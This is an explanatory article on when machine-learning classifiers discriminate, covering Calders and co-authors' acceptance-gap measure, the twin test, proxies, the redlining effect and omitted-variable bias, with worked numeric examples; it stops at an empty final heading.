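# When does a classifier discriminate? The Calders definition, methods for learning unbiased classifiers, and rival definitions of fairness

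## What does it mean to say that a classifier discriminates?

A classifier is a rule that assigns each person or other case one of a fixed set of labels. A bank can use one to mark loan applicants as likely or unlikely to repay, and an employer can use one to pick out the applicants it wants to hire. A computer usually derives the rule from records of past cases. Roughly speaking, a classifier discriminates when people fare worse under it because of their sex, ethnicity or another characteristic that should not affect the decision. In 2009 Toon Calders, a computer scientist then at Eindhoven University of Technology, and several co-authors began to publish methods for learning classifiers that avoid this, even when the records are full of prejudiced decisions.

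Roughly speaking, a classifier can discriminate in two ways. It can give different answers to a man and a woman who are alike in every other respect. It can also give men as a whole the good answer much more often than women as a whole. A classifier can avoid either kind of discrimination without avoiding the other.

### Learning from past cases

A learning algorithm builds a classifier from a table in which each row describes one person and each column holds one attribute, such as age. *What Is Data Mining and How Does It Work?* (Calders and Custers, 2013) describes a car insurer that has records of its clients' gender, age, residential area and type of car, and wants to place a new customer in a risk category. The insurer can count the claims of its old clients, so it adds a column with their risk categories. The entry in this column is the label. The other columns that the classifier may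 use are its features. The algorithm searches the table for patterns that connect features with labels, and returns a rule. *Why Unbiased Computational Processes Can Lead to Discriminative Decision Procedures* (Calders and Žliobaitė, 2013) gives the example that a man with a sports car is a high risk. The algorithm can find this rule even if nobody at the company suspected it beforehand.

Features and labels also become available at different times. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) describes a parole board that wants to know which prisoners a court will convict again within five years. The board must have the features when it decides, but the label arrives five years later. So the board learns from earlier parolees, for whom it has both, and applies the result to prisoners for whom it has only the features.

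Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of people for whom the prediction matches the label, and check it on labelled cases that they kept out of the learning. Accuracy therefore measures agreement with the labels, which may be unreliable. Calders and Žliobaitė separate objective labels, such as whether a customer repaid a loan or a driver tested positive for alcohol, from subjective ones, such as whether a personnel manager considered a candidate "suitable". Another manager might have disagreed, and a classifier that reproduces the first manager's opinions perfectly also reproduces that manager's prejudices. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, imagine an employment bureau whose records show companies favouring white men for higher board functions year after year. A model learned directly from those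 records will go on favouring them.

Objective labels reduce the risk of discrimination but don't remove it, because someone still chooses which people to include in the data. In another invented case, from Calders and Žliobaitė, the police run many alcohol checks on young drivers but stop people over 40 only on strong suspicion. Each test result is correct, but the data include few middle-aged women, and an unusually high share of them are drunk. A classifier trained on these data could therefore rate women over 40 as especially dangerous drivers.

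In all of these cases, if anything discriminates, it is the finished classifier. Žliobaitė (2015) stresses in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* that the learning algorithm only produces the classifier, and that nobody uses the algorithm itself to decide about people. She adds that a biased official may decide differently from one case to the next, whereas a classifier applies its bias consistently and to far more people.

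### Sensitive attributes and better outcomes

A sensitive attribute is a recorded characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which decisions should not rest. Lawyers call these protected characteristics. Computer scientists cannot tell from the data which attributes are sensitive, and generally take the list from the law. Acas, the British public body that advises on workplace disputes, lists nine characteristics under the Equality Act 2010, including age, disability, race, sex and pregnancy. *Non-discrimination law in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) counts six in the four main European Union directives on discrimination. A sensitive attribute can have two values or many, or it can be a number, such as age. Calders and his co-authors usually reduce it to two values, one for the group that may be suffering discrimination and one for everyone else.

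The values of a sensitive attribute need no ranking, but a classifier can discriminate only if some labels are better to receive than others. Žliobaitė calls such labels "polar". For example, getting a loan is better than not getting one, and an interest rate of 3% is better than one of 5%. If no label is better than another, a classifier may label men and women quite differently without treating anyone badly.

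An example from Kamiran and Calders helps show what the ranking adds. Several researchers tour hospitals with a questionnaire that includes vague items, such as whether the patient is anxious. The researcher covering the Eindhoven area says yes more readily than the others, so a model trained on the pooled answers will predict unusually high anxiety among patients there. Statistically, this looks just like sex bias in hiring, because a label depends on something it shouldn't, and Kamiran and Calders propose the same family of corrections for it. But the problem in the survey is measurement error. Being recorded as anxious is neither a benefit withheld nor a burden imposed, so calling it discrimination against Eindhoven would stretch the word considerably.

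"Better" means better for the person who receives the label. Kamiran and Calders write "+" for the outcome that the people in the data would want and "−" for the other. The organisation may not share that preference. An insurer finds "high risk" as useful to know as "low risk", but a customer labelled "high risk" pays more.

### Ten job applicants

In 2009, Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy used a small example that Kamiran and Calders later reused. It is a table of ten job applicants, with the selection result in the last column.

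| Applicant | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | Native | High school | Board | + |
| 2 | Man | Native | University | Board | + |
| 3 | Man | Native | High school | Board | + |
| 4 | Man | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | + |
| 5 | Man | Non-native | University | Healthcare | − |
| 6 | Woman | Non-native | University | Education | − |
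| 7 | Woman | Native | High school | Education | − |
| 8 | Woman | Native | None | Healthcare | + |
| 9 | Woman | Non-native | University | Education | − |
| 10 | Woman | Native | High school | Board | + |

The label is the outcome, and "+" means that the applicant got the job. Kamiran and Calders take sex as the sensitive attribute. They could have taken ethnicity, where the difference is even larger, since five of the six natives got the job and one of the four non-natives did.

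Start with the groups. Four of the five men succeeded and two of the five women, so the acceptance rates are 80% and 40%. Anyone who thinks of discrimination as a difference between groups will see a gap of 40 percentage points and want an explanation. (With ten people, chance is one possible explanation. A real investigation would need far more cases.)

Only one of the five women in the table, applicant 10, matches any of the men on ethnicity, degree and job type. She is a native with a high-school degree who applied for a board job, and applicants 1 and 3 are men with the same entries. All three got the job. Three other women come close to matching a man. Applicants 6 and 9 differ from applicant 5 only in sex and job type, and all three were turned down. Applicant 7 differs from applicants 1 and 3 in the same two respects. The men got the job and she did not, but we can't tell from the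 table whether sex or job type made the difference. The only exact comparison therefore shows no unequal treatment, but this is weak evidence of fairness because the other four women have no exact counterpart.

People made these decisions. Suppose the employer now wants a classifier to make them instead. A crude classifier would accept every man and reject every woman, and its predictions would agree with seven of the ten labels. It would clearly discriminate, because it would accept applicant 1 and reject applicant 10, who differs from him only in sex.

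A different rule fits the data better. It rejects everyone who applied for a job in education and accepts everyone else. It gets nine of the ten labels right, missing only applicant 5, and does not use sex. Two people who apply for the same type of job always get the same decision, so no pair of matched applicants could have grounds for complaint. Yet the rule accepts all five men and only two of the five women, a difference of 60 percentage points, which is larger than the difference in the employer's own decisions.

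### Proxies

The rule about education jobs has this effect because job type reveals a good deal about an applicant's sex. All three applicants for education jobs are women, and three of the four applicants for board jobs are men. A feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute is a proxy for it. The standard example is the postcode, which can reveal ethnicity wherever people of the same background tend to live near one another. Calders and Žliobaitė give a more obvious example, marital status, where "wife" or "husband" states the person's gender, though "divorced" does not. Other proxies are hard to spot. Tschantz mentions taste in music as a possible proxy for race, and notes that an algorithm can combine several features that each seem harmless into a proxy nobody intended.

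How strong a proxy one attribute is for another depends on the population, since two attributes may be closely correlated in one country but barely correlated worldwide. Tschantz also separates two claims that people often confuse. "Zip code is a proxy for race" can mean only that the two are correlated, and a classifier that does not use zip code cannot do harm through it. "The scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" also means that zip code affects the scores.

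Proxies are awkward because many of them are also good evidence about something legitimate. A mortgage applicant's address is evidence of their likely ethnicity, but also of the value of the house, which the lender has good reason to consider. The same goes for job type in the table. If there were fewer posts in education than in healthcare, the lower acceptance rate in education would have an ordinary cause, and it would be debatable whether the resulting gap between men and women counts as discrimination.

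Some authors use "proxy" the other way round, for a sensitive attribute that stands in for a feature nobody recorded. Calders and Žliobaitė invent eight drivers, four aggressive and four calm. Three of the aggressive drivers are high risks, and none of the calm ones are. The insurer cannot observe driving style, so it uses what it can observe, including gender, which is correlated with driving style. Gender is then a proxy for temperament, and a calm man may pay more than an aggressive woman of the same age in the same car. The insurer bears men no ill will, and knowing the customer's gender may well improve its predictions, but the calm man is still charged for how other men drive.

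In the more common sense, an innocent-looking feature stands in for the sensitive attribute. This is a problem for the most obvious remedy, withholding that attribute from the classifier. Tschantz reports that few researchers favour this remedy, because a learning algorithm can in effect reconstruct the missing attribute from the other features. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, nevertheless still describes this approach, "fairness through unawareness", as the dominant paradigm.

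### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law has two concepts that correspond fairly well to the comparison of persons and the comparison of groups. The British government's guide *Discrimination: your rights* defines direct discrimination as treating someone with a protected characteristic less favourably than others. Acas gives the example of Mo, a woman who applies to a company that sells farm machinery. The employer turns her down, believing that men have better technical skills and more credibility with customers. We can see what is wrong by asking whether a man with Mo's qualifications would have fared better. The EU's Racial Equality Directive, which Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues quote, also uses a comparison with someone "in a comparable situation", who may be hypothetical.

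Indirect discrimination involves a rule that is the same for everyone but puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Žliobaitė's example is a club that accepts only a driver's licence as proof of identity. Visually impaired people cannot get a licence, so the rule excludes them as a group. Comparing how often each group gets in would reveal this. Comparing matched individuals would not, because a blind guest and a sighted guest who both lack a licence are both turned away. However, a difference in acceptance rates does not establish that the rule is unlawful, because a rule with such an effect can be lawful if there is a good enough justification for it, and the rates do not show whether there is one.

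## What exactly did Calders and his co-authors define?

When Calders and his co-authors built learning methods, from 2009 on, they measured discrimination as a difference between groups. In a 2013 chapter, Calders and Žliobaitė instead defined it by comparing two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. They used this definition to judge invented examples and did not turn it into a measure. The same classifier can be discriminatory under one of these approaches and not under the other.

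### The papers of 2009 and 2010

In *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), Kamiran and Calders described the task as "learning unbiased models on biased training data". They changed the records as little as possible to make them unbiased, then trained a classifier on the altered records. That December, they and Pechenizkiy presented *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009) at a workshop in Miami. There they asked for an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a chosen two-valued attribute. They meant statistical independence, so learning an applicant's sex, for example, should not help anyone guess the prediction. This is a property of all the predictions together, so nobody can check it by looking at one pair of applicants.

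A year later, Calders and Sicco Verwer still used the language of independence in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*. The paper won a Test of Time Award in 2020, according to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020).

Berendt (2020), in *Algorithmic discrimination*, credits Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini with treating the subject formally before Calders and his colleagues did. The three introduced "discrimination-aware data mining" in 2008. They took the rules that a program had found in the data, computed how discriminatory each one was, and discarded those above a threshold. Calders and his colleagues wanted to judge a finished classifier as a whole, so they needed a single number for all its decisions.

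### The acceptance gap

Kamiran and Calders spell out that number in their 2011 article, which extends the earlier papers. They give the sensitive attribute S two values, b for the "deprived" group and w for everyone else, and define the discrimination of a classifier C as

P(C(X) = + | S = w) − P(C(X) = + | S = b).

This is the acceptance rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group. Calders and his co-authors call it "discrimination" or "dependency". "Acceptance gap" is more neutral because it leaves open whether the difference is wrong. If the gap is zero, the predictions are independent of S, as the Miami paper requires. If it is negative, the group that the analyst marked as deprived has the higher acceptance rate.

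The same subtraction works for the labels in a table of past decisions. In the table of ten job applicants, the gap is 40 percentage points. A classifier's gap can be larger than the gap in the data, as it was for the rule that rejected everyone who applied for a job in education.

Why subtract the two rates, rather than divide them or do something more elaborate? Kamiran and Calders start from the way a statistician would test whether an employer prefers men. Let x₁ and x₂ be the observed hiring rates of men and women, n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the two groups, and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations. A common test, the two-sample t test, uses the quantity

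(x₁ − x₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

The acceptance gap is the numerator. The denominator measures how much the gap would vary by chance, and it shrinks as the groups grow. For the ten applicants, the expression comes to about 1.3, too little to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. With a hundred applicants and the same two hiring rates, it would be about 4.4, which is strong evidence of a difference, even though women would be no worse off relative to men than before. Kamiran and Calders keep only the numerator because they want to know how severe the difference is, not how sure we can be that it exists.

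This argument for the difference is reasonable but not decisive. Calders and his co-authors acknowledge that similar arguments could support a ratio or a measure from information theory, and say they prefer the difference because its meaning is clear and intuitive. The choice matters most when few people succeed. If a company hires 5% of the men who apply and 1% of the women, the difference is only 4 percentage points, but men are five times as likely to be hired.

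Their remark that a statistically significant difference in hiring rates would indicate discrimination is weaker, because significance only makes chance an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out other explanations, such as more of the men having the required qualification. Two of the same authors soon made this point against their own methods. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders object that existing techniques try to remove the whole difference, although another attribute such as education level may explain part of it.

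### Three assumptions

Kamiran and Calders seek a classifier with high accuracy and low discrimination. Improving one usually worsens the other, so they make three assumptions, which they call strong, to define what counts as a good solution.

They assume that the goal is the most accurate classifier among those with a gap of zero. Accuracy is an odd goal here, because a fair classifier should sometimes disagree with labels that prejudiced managers supplied. Kamiran and Calders concede that the choice is debatable, but argue that any other standard would require guessing which labels are wrong, and would favour algorithms built on the same guess. They think accuracy is clearly the right goal when the labels are correct and the sensitive attribute is only a proxy for something unrecorded.

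They also assume that the finished classifier should ideally not use the sensitive attribute to make predictions, though the algorithm may use it during training. A classifier with access to each applicant's sex could close the gap by accepting weaker women and rejecting stronger men, and Kamiran and Calders worry that an organisation might have to defend such "reverse discrimination" in court. They add that it would be contradictory to use sex to ensure that decisions don't depend on sex. In the same article, they mathematically analyse the best possible trade-off between accuracy and discrimination, but reject the classifiers that achieve it as practical solutions because those classifiers use the sensitive attribute.

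The remaining assumption is that the classifier should accept roughly the same share of people as the original decisions did. A bank can make only so many loans, and a university has only so many places. Without this assumption, a classifier could easily reach a gap of zero by accepting everyone or no one. In the table of applicants, six people got a job. A classifier that also accepts six people and has no gap must accept three men and three women, which is one fewer man and one more woman than the employer accepted.

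The assumption that a classifier does not use the sensitive attribute indirectly introduces a comparison between persons, because such a classifier cannot treat a man and a woman with the same features differently. Kamiran and Calders don't present it in those terms, though in the same article they describe discrimination in words as "unfair and unequal treatment of individuals of a certain group". If they had measured discrimination by comparing matched people, every classifier that met their assumption would have had a perfect score, and they could not have used the measure to find out which of their methods worked better.

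### Two people who differ only by gender

In the 2013 chapter, Calders and Žliobaitė ask how a learning process that aims only at accuracy can still produce a discriminating classifier. They write that a classifier discriminates if it predicts different labels for "two persons which only differ by their gender", with gender as an example of a sensitive attribute. In brackets, they add that the two may also differ in "some characteristics irrelevant for the classification problem at hand".

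In one of Calders and Žliobaitė's examples, a university learns one admission model from its past male applicants and another from its past female applicants. Neither model contains gender as a feature. But because the university used to demand more of women, the model for men accepts anyone who scores above 70 on a test, while the model for women requires at least 80. A man and a woman both score 75 and have the same level, B, but only the man is accepted. Calders and Žliobaitė count this as discrimination. There is also an acceptance gap, since the models accept three of the four men in the table and two of the four women. If the university used a cutoff of 80 for everyone, it would accept two men and two women, which would remove both the unequal treatment and the gap. The two are different ideas, although they coincide in this example.

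The words in brackets rule out an excuse. Without them, a bank could say that it rejected a woman for wearing a skirt and would have rejected a man in a skirt too. Calders and Žliobaitė reply that wearing a skirt is highly correlated with gender and irrelevant to creditworthiness, so a man in trousers and a woman in a skirt still count as a matched pair.

This makes the definition much stricter than it first appears. In another of their tables, a lender has accepted four European customers, whose postcodes all start with 12, and rejected four Asian customers, whose postcodes all start with 10. A model trained without the ethnicity column may learn to accept customers whose postcodes start with 12. Calders and Žliobaitė say that customers 4 and 5, an Asian and a European with ten years of work experience each, have identical characteristics except ethnicity and get different decisions. But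 their postcodes are 1011 and 1200, so they are identical only if one treats the postcode as irrelevant. As the chapter's mortgage example shows, a lender may have good reason to consider where a house is. Someone therefore has to decide which characteristics are relevant before anyone can tell from the data whether this model discriminates.

Taken literally, the clause also covers cases that have nothing to do with gender. Suppose a bank rejects everyone who lives at an odd house number. A man at number 12 and a woman at number 13, alike in every relevant respect, get different answers. The bank therefore discriminates by gender according to the definition, even though its rule affects men and women equally. Calders and Žliobaitė surely didn't intend this, since they object to the skirt partly because of its correlation with gender. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*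 (2022) contains a later definition, called "individual discrimination", that avoids the problem. It allows the two people to differ in features closely related to the protected attribute but requires them to agree on all unrelated ones, which would include the house number.

Calders and Žliobaitė sometimes drop the clause. At the end of the chapter they describe a discriminatory model as one that gives different predictions to candidates who differ only in the sensitive attribute. They then point out that most people in complex data have no such "identical twin", and call measuring discrimination an urgent open problem. By then Calders had been publishing measurements of the gap in acceptance rates for four years, and that gap can be measured without identical twins.

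### The twin test

Žliobaitė's 2015 survey combines the two comparisons in a two-part definition. People with similar non-protected characteristics should receive similar predictions, and differences between groups may be only as large as those characteristics justify. She illustrates the first part with what she calls the twin test, in which twins who differ only in gender should get the same prediction. Unlike Calders and Žliobaitė's 2013 definition, this part makes no exception for irrelevant characteristics.

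Write x for a person's features and s for the value of the sensitive attribute. A classifier f passes the twin test if

f(x, s) = f(x, s′) for every x and every pair of values s and s′.

A classifier that never receives s always passes, because its prediction is a function g(x) of the features alone and doesn't depend on s. Conversely, if changing s never changes the prediction of f, a classifier with no access to s could make the same predictions for everybody. Verma and Rubin, in *Fairness Definitions Explained* (2018), list "causal discrimination" and "fairness through unawareness" as separate definitions. The first concerns whether the output changes when only the sensitive attribute does, and the second whether the classifier uses that attribute at all. A classifier could take sex as an input and ignore it, but its decisions would be indistinguishable from those of a classifier that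 never received it.

Žliobaitė's formula is E(ŷ | X, S) = E(ŷ | X), where ŷ is the prediction. Under this formula, the average prediction among people with given features should not depend on the sensitive attribute. This is nearly the same as the condition on f, but an average exists only for combinations of features and sensitive attribute that occur. For example, a classifier might accept every board applicant and also any man who applied for a job in education, though no man in the table did. Its decisions about the ten applicants would satisfy Žliobaitė's formula. The condition on f would fail, because a man with the features of applicant 7 would get the job that she did not, but detecting this requires testing the classifier on an invented man.

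Žliobaitė considers passing the twin test necessary but not sufficient. Her example is redlining, refusing loans to residents of selected neighbourhoods. A white and a black resident of the same street are both refused, so each is treated like their twin. But the banks chose neighbourhoods where many more non-white people lived than average, so the refusals hurt the non-white population more.

The part of her definition about groups is meant to catch this. If the features are related to the sensitive attribute, how predictions depend on them has to satisfy a constraint, which she writes e*. She doesn't say what e* is. She calls finding and justifying it "non-trivial and very challenging", and reports that much of the field's effort goes into it. So under her definition group differences need a justification, but she doesn't specify which justifications are good enough. If none is, the gap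 has to be zero, which is Kamiran and Calders's goal.

### Three rules for ten applicants

In the table of job applicants, the acceptance gap between the sexes is 40 points, but the only exact match between them gives no sign of unequal treatment. We can't ask the employer what they would have decided about people who never applied. With a classifier, though, we can change each applicant's sex, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. The table below shows the results for three simple rules.

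| Rule | Men accepted | Women accepted | Acceptance gap | Decisions that change with sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept board applicants | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40 points | 0 of 10 |
| Accept men for board, women for education | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 points | 7 of 10 |
| Accept natives | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 points | 0 of 10 |

The rule "accept board applicants" ignores sex and therefore passes the twin test. It has the same gap as the employer's decisions, and agrees with eight of the ten. We can see exactly where its gap comes from. For any rule g that ignores the sensitive attribute, with g(x) = 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the gap equals

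Σ g(x) · [P(x | w) − P(x | b)],

summed over all combinations of features x. Each bracket states how much more common a combination is in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. Men make up three of the four board applicants, so 60% of the men fit the rule and 20% of the women. If features were equally distributed in both groups, every bracket would be zero, and a classifier that passed the twin test could not have a gap.

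The rule "accept men for board, women for education", by contrast, has no acceptance gap, because it accepts three men and three women. It fills six places, as the employer did. But its decision depends on sex for everyone except the three healthcare applicants, whom it rejects either way. Applicant 1 would lose his board job if he were a woman, and applicant 6 would lose her job in education if she were a man. Applicant 10, who matches applicants 1 and 3 in everything but sex, is rejected and would have good reason to complain. The rule also gets only four of the ten labels right, but someone who checked only the acceptance gap would find nothing wrong with it.

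With sex as the sensitive attribute, "Accept natives" passes both tests and meets all three of Kamiran and Calders's assumptions. It has an acceptance gap of zero, does not use sex and accepts six people. Its eight correct labels are the most any rule can get while accepting three men and three women, because four of the men but only two of the women have a positive label. However, it rejects every non-native applicant. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, the acceptance gap is 100 points and all ten decisions change. Both ideas apply to one chosen attribute at a time, so passing for sex is no evidence of passing for ethnicity.

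## Why does removing the sensitive attribute not remove the discrimination?

A classifier that never receives an applicant's sex always passes the twin test, but it can still accept far more men than women. If past decisions favoured men and the remaining features correlate with sex, a classifier trained on those decisions will tend to favour applicants with features that are common among men. Kamiran and Calders call the discrimination that remains after the sensitive attribute is removed the "redlining effect".

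### How the gap comes back

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women, all equally qualified, apply to an employer who prefers men. The employer hires 70 of the men and 30 of the women. In their applications, 80 of the men and 20 of the women mention rugby, which does not affect the employer's decisions. A developer then deletes sex from the records and trains a classifier on the only feature left, whether the applicant mentioned rugby.

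| Application | Men hired | Women hired | All hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions rugby | 56 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62 of 100 |
| Does not mention rugby | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 38 of 100 |

Men had a 70% chance of getting a job and women had a 30% chance, whether or not they mentioned rugby. But without the column for sex, mentioning rugby appears to help, because 62% of those who mentioned it got a job and only 38% of the others did. The most accurate rule is therefore to accept everyone who mentions rugby and reject everyone else. This rule accepts 80 men and 20 women, a gap of 60 percentage points, compared with 40 in the employer's own decisions.

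The gap grows because the employer only tended to favour men, whereas the classifier applies a fixed rule. Deleting sex did limit the gap, because the most accurate rule with sex in the data would have been to accept every man and no women, a gap of 100 points.

In general, a model that does not receive S can at best learn the average success rate of people with features x:

P(+ | x) = P(+ | x, w) · P(w | x) + P(+ | x, b) · P(b | x).

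As before, w is the advantaged group and b the disadvantaged one. For applicants who mention rugby, the sum is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The classifier picks up the bias only if two conditions hold. First, past labels must depend on S even among people with the same features, since otherwise the two success rates are equal and the mix of groups doesn't matter. Second, the features must carry information about S. If they don't, the mix is the same for every x, and the bias cannot favour one kind of applicant over another. When both conditions hold, the algorithm can reproduce the bias by counting which applicants succeeded, without inferring anyone's sex.

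### Three sources of bias

In their 2013 chapter in Custers, Calders and colleagues' *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society*, Calders and Žliobaitė blame the assumptions of most learning methods that the data are correct and represent the population well. They name incorrect labels, sampling bias and incomplete data as three ways these assumptions can fail.

Some labels in the rugby example are incorrect, because equally good applicants received different ones. Žliobaitė and colleagues propose a simple model of how such labels arise. A decision maker scores each candidate's qualifications fairly, then adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and accepts everyone above a threshold. The bias changes the outcome only for people near the threshold, which the researchers say is consistent with experiments on discrimination. If the model is right, most labels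 in a biased data set are correct, and the wrong ones belong to borderline candidates, where an auditor would have the most trouble spotting them.

Sampling bias can occur even when every label is correct. The invented police force stops drivers over 40 only on strong suspicion. It might find 50 drunk drivers among 1,000 young people and 10 among 20 women over 40. The rates are 5% and 50%, but the second is a poor estimate of the rate among women over 40 in general. Deleting age and sex does not correct the bias. If most of the 20 women drove estate cars and few of the young people did, a classifier will treat driving an estate car as a sign of drunkenness.

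A group can also be so small that the algorithm mostly learns the pattern of the larger one. Amir Haeri and Zweig (2020), in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, invent a set of job applicants with more men than women. The suitable men stand out by their years of experience and the suitable women by their university grades. A linear classifier that ignores sex learns to predict suitability from experience, and is right about 97% of the men but only 64% of the women. Its overall accuracy of 88% doesn't show this difference. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, describes this as a general problem because algorithms usually maximise overall accuracy and don't control how errors are distributed across groups.

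In that example, two separate models, one for each sex, classify everyone correctly. But they could give different answers to a man and a woman with the same grades and experience, which Calders and Žliobaitė would count as discrimination. Amir Haeri and Zweig accept the use of sex because they think banning it makes sense for human decision makers but not for algorithms, whose decisions anyone can examine directly for fairness. They chose the example's numbers to make their point, but they also tested three real data sets and found that leaving out the sensitive attribute can make a classifier less fair. They advise checking this separately for each data set and algorithm.

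Data are incomplete when they lack information that matters to the prediction. Kamiran and Calders imagine a bank that wants to know whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage if the borrower lost their job. The bank can't observe this, but suppose it is correlated with ethnicity. Using ethnicity would then make the bank's predictions more accurate, but an applicant whose parents would help could be refused because other families in the same ethnic group have less to give. If the bank deletes ethnicity, a postcode that reveals ethnicity can have the same effect. Unlike in the rugby example, the labels are correct records of who repaid.

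### Omitted-variable bias

Leaving out the sensitive attribute also makes the data incomplete. Statisticians have long known that omitting a relevant variable can bias a regression, and Žliobaitė and Custers (2016), in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*, apply this result to discrimination. In their example, an analyst wants to predict salary. Education is a legitimate feature, and ethnicity is the sensitive attribute.

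Let y be an employee's salary and x their years of education after school, and let s be 1 for members of the ethnic majority and 0 for members of a minority. Suppose that past salaries followed the equation

y = α + βx + γs + e,

where e is random noise and γ is a bonus for belonging to the majority. An analyst deletes s and fits a straight line, y = a + bx. The usual method, least squares, sets the slope to

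b = Cov(x, y) / Var(x).

Var(x) measures how much education varies, and Cov(x, y) measures how far education and salary rise and fall together. If we replace y with the equation for past salaries, the constant α drops out, and so does the noise, on average. What remains is

b = β + γ · Cov(x, s) / Var(x).

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if there was no bonus or if education and ethnicity are uncorrelated. Otherwise the slope mixes the value of education with part of the bonus.

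For example, suppose eight employees have salaries of exactly 20 + 2x + 8s thousand euros, where x is years of education and s is 1 for members of the majority and 0 for everyone else. Each year of education adds €2,000 to an employee's salary, and belonging to the majority adds €8,000.

| Group | Years of education | Employees | Actual salary | Prediction without ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
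| Majority | 4 | 3 | 36 | 34 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | 28 | 22 |
| Minority | 4 | 1 | 28 | 34 |
| Minority | 0 | 3 | 20 | 22 |

Here Cov(x, s) is 0.5 and Var(x) is 4, so the slope is 2 + 8 × 0.5/4 = 3. The fitted line is 22 + 3x, which overstates the value of a year of education by half.

The model predicts the same salary for any two people with the same education, so it passes the twin test. But its predictions average €31,000 for the majority and €25,000 for the minority. Majority employees have two more years of education on average, which is worth €4,000. The other €2,000 of the difference is left over from the old bonus.

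In general, the part of the bonus that remains is γr², where r is the correlation between x and s. Here r² is 0.25, so a quarter of the bonus remains. When a linear model has several features, r² becomes the share of the variation in s that they explain together, and adding a feature can never lower it. A model with enough features can therefore reproduce almost the whole bonus without data on anyone's ethnicity. The minority would still be disadvantaged if it were the better educated group, because the covariance would then be negative and the model would undervalue education.

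### Evidence from simulated and real data

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested whether a classifier would recover a known bias in this way. They simulated 10,000 men and 10,000 women applying to a university to study medicine or computer science. Each applicant received a random test score from 1 to 100, independent of gender and programme. In one version, men needed more than 65 to get in and women more than 75, whichever programme they chose, so the university accepted 35% of the men and 25% of the women. The researchers then used only the test score and programme to train a decision tree, a classifier that sorts people by a series of questions about their features.

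When men and women chose medicine equally often, the tree's decisions showed no gender gap. More of the bias returned as programme and gender became more closely related.

Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men choose medicine. Among applicants with scores from 66 to 75, the university accepts every man and rejects every woman, so it accepts 80% of the computer scientists and only 20% of the medics. The most accurate tree therefore accepts medics who score above 75 and computer scientists who score above 65, although the university made no distinction between the programmes. This tree accepts 33% of the men and 27% of the women, so 6 points of the original 10-point gap remain. It agrees with 98% of the university's decisions, while a tree that ignored the programme could agree with only 95%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have good reason to keep the programme in.

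In another version, medicine also had a higher standard for everyone, and the tree reproduced just as much gender bias. Deleting the programme as well would remove the bias, but it would also remove information about a real difference in standards.

This simulation can show the mechanism but not how strong it is in practice, because the researchers chose every number. They also trained trees without gender on two real data sets. The task in Adult, a set of American census records, is to predict whether a person has a high income. The task in the data from the Dutch census of 2001 is to tell high-income from low-income professions. The redlining effect was clear in Adult, where the gender column was partly redundant because the attribute "relationship" has values such as "husband" and "wife". The effect was weaker in the Dutch data, where many of the attributes are not strongly correlated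 with gender.

Kamiran and Calders also found in their experiments that removing the sensitive attribute does not always remove the discrimination. In the Adult dataset, however, some of the income difference between men and women may not be discrimination. The men worked 42.4 hours a week on average and the women 36.4, and longer hours would explain some difference in income even if every employer were fair.

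Adult and the Dutch data describe each person by only about a dozen attributes. An organisation that knows more about people has more potential proxies, and some of these can't be removed by deleting a column from a table. For example, in the University of Helsinki interview *Algorithms can be biased if trained on biased data*, Žliobaitė mentions that an algorithm might pick up a person's ethnic background from the words they use.

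### The case for collecting sensitive data

Žliobaitė and Custers conclude that regulators' aim of preventing discrimination by automated decisions conflicts with their aim of having organisations collect as little private data as possible. A developer needs the sensitive attribute to find out how much of a pattern is due to it. In the salary example, a regression that includes ethnicity separates the €2,000 for education from the €8,000 for belonging to the majority. The developer can then keep the amount for education and replace the amount for ethnicity with one that is the same for everyone. The finished model does not require a new employee's ethnicity, so the argument supports collecting sensitive data about past cases, but not from every applicant.

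The developer also needs the attribute to detect discrimination, because calculating an acceptance gap requires knowing who belongs to which group. CIPL (2025), a policy think tank, gives the example of a bank that wants to know whether its system disproportionately denies mortgages to people of a certain ethnicity. It adds that the ICO, the British data protection regulator, accepts that organisations may need sensitive data to assess the risk of discrimination and retrain their models.

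European law makes this difficult. IAPP's *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* explains that the General Data Protection Regulation in principle bans using data on ethnicity, religion and sexual preference, and that an organisation often doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity. The European Commission's proposed AI Act included an exception for organisations that audit their AI systems. Žliobaitė reports that the lawyers she spoke to strictly favoured removing the sensitive attribute, even though this doesn't solve the problem.

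Including the attribute does not always work, however. The regression correctly separates the effect of education from that of ethnicity only if it includes everything else that matters. If family support affects risk and is correlated with ethnicity, but the bank has no data on it, the coefficient for ethnicity will combine past prejudice with a real difference in risk. The bank could not tell from its data how much of the coefficient is due to each.

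### What removal still achieves

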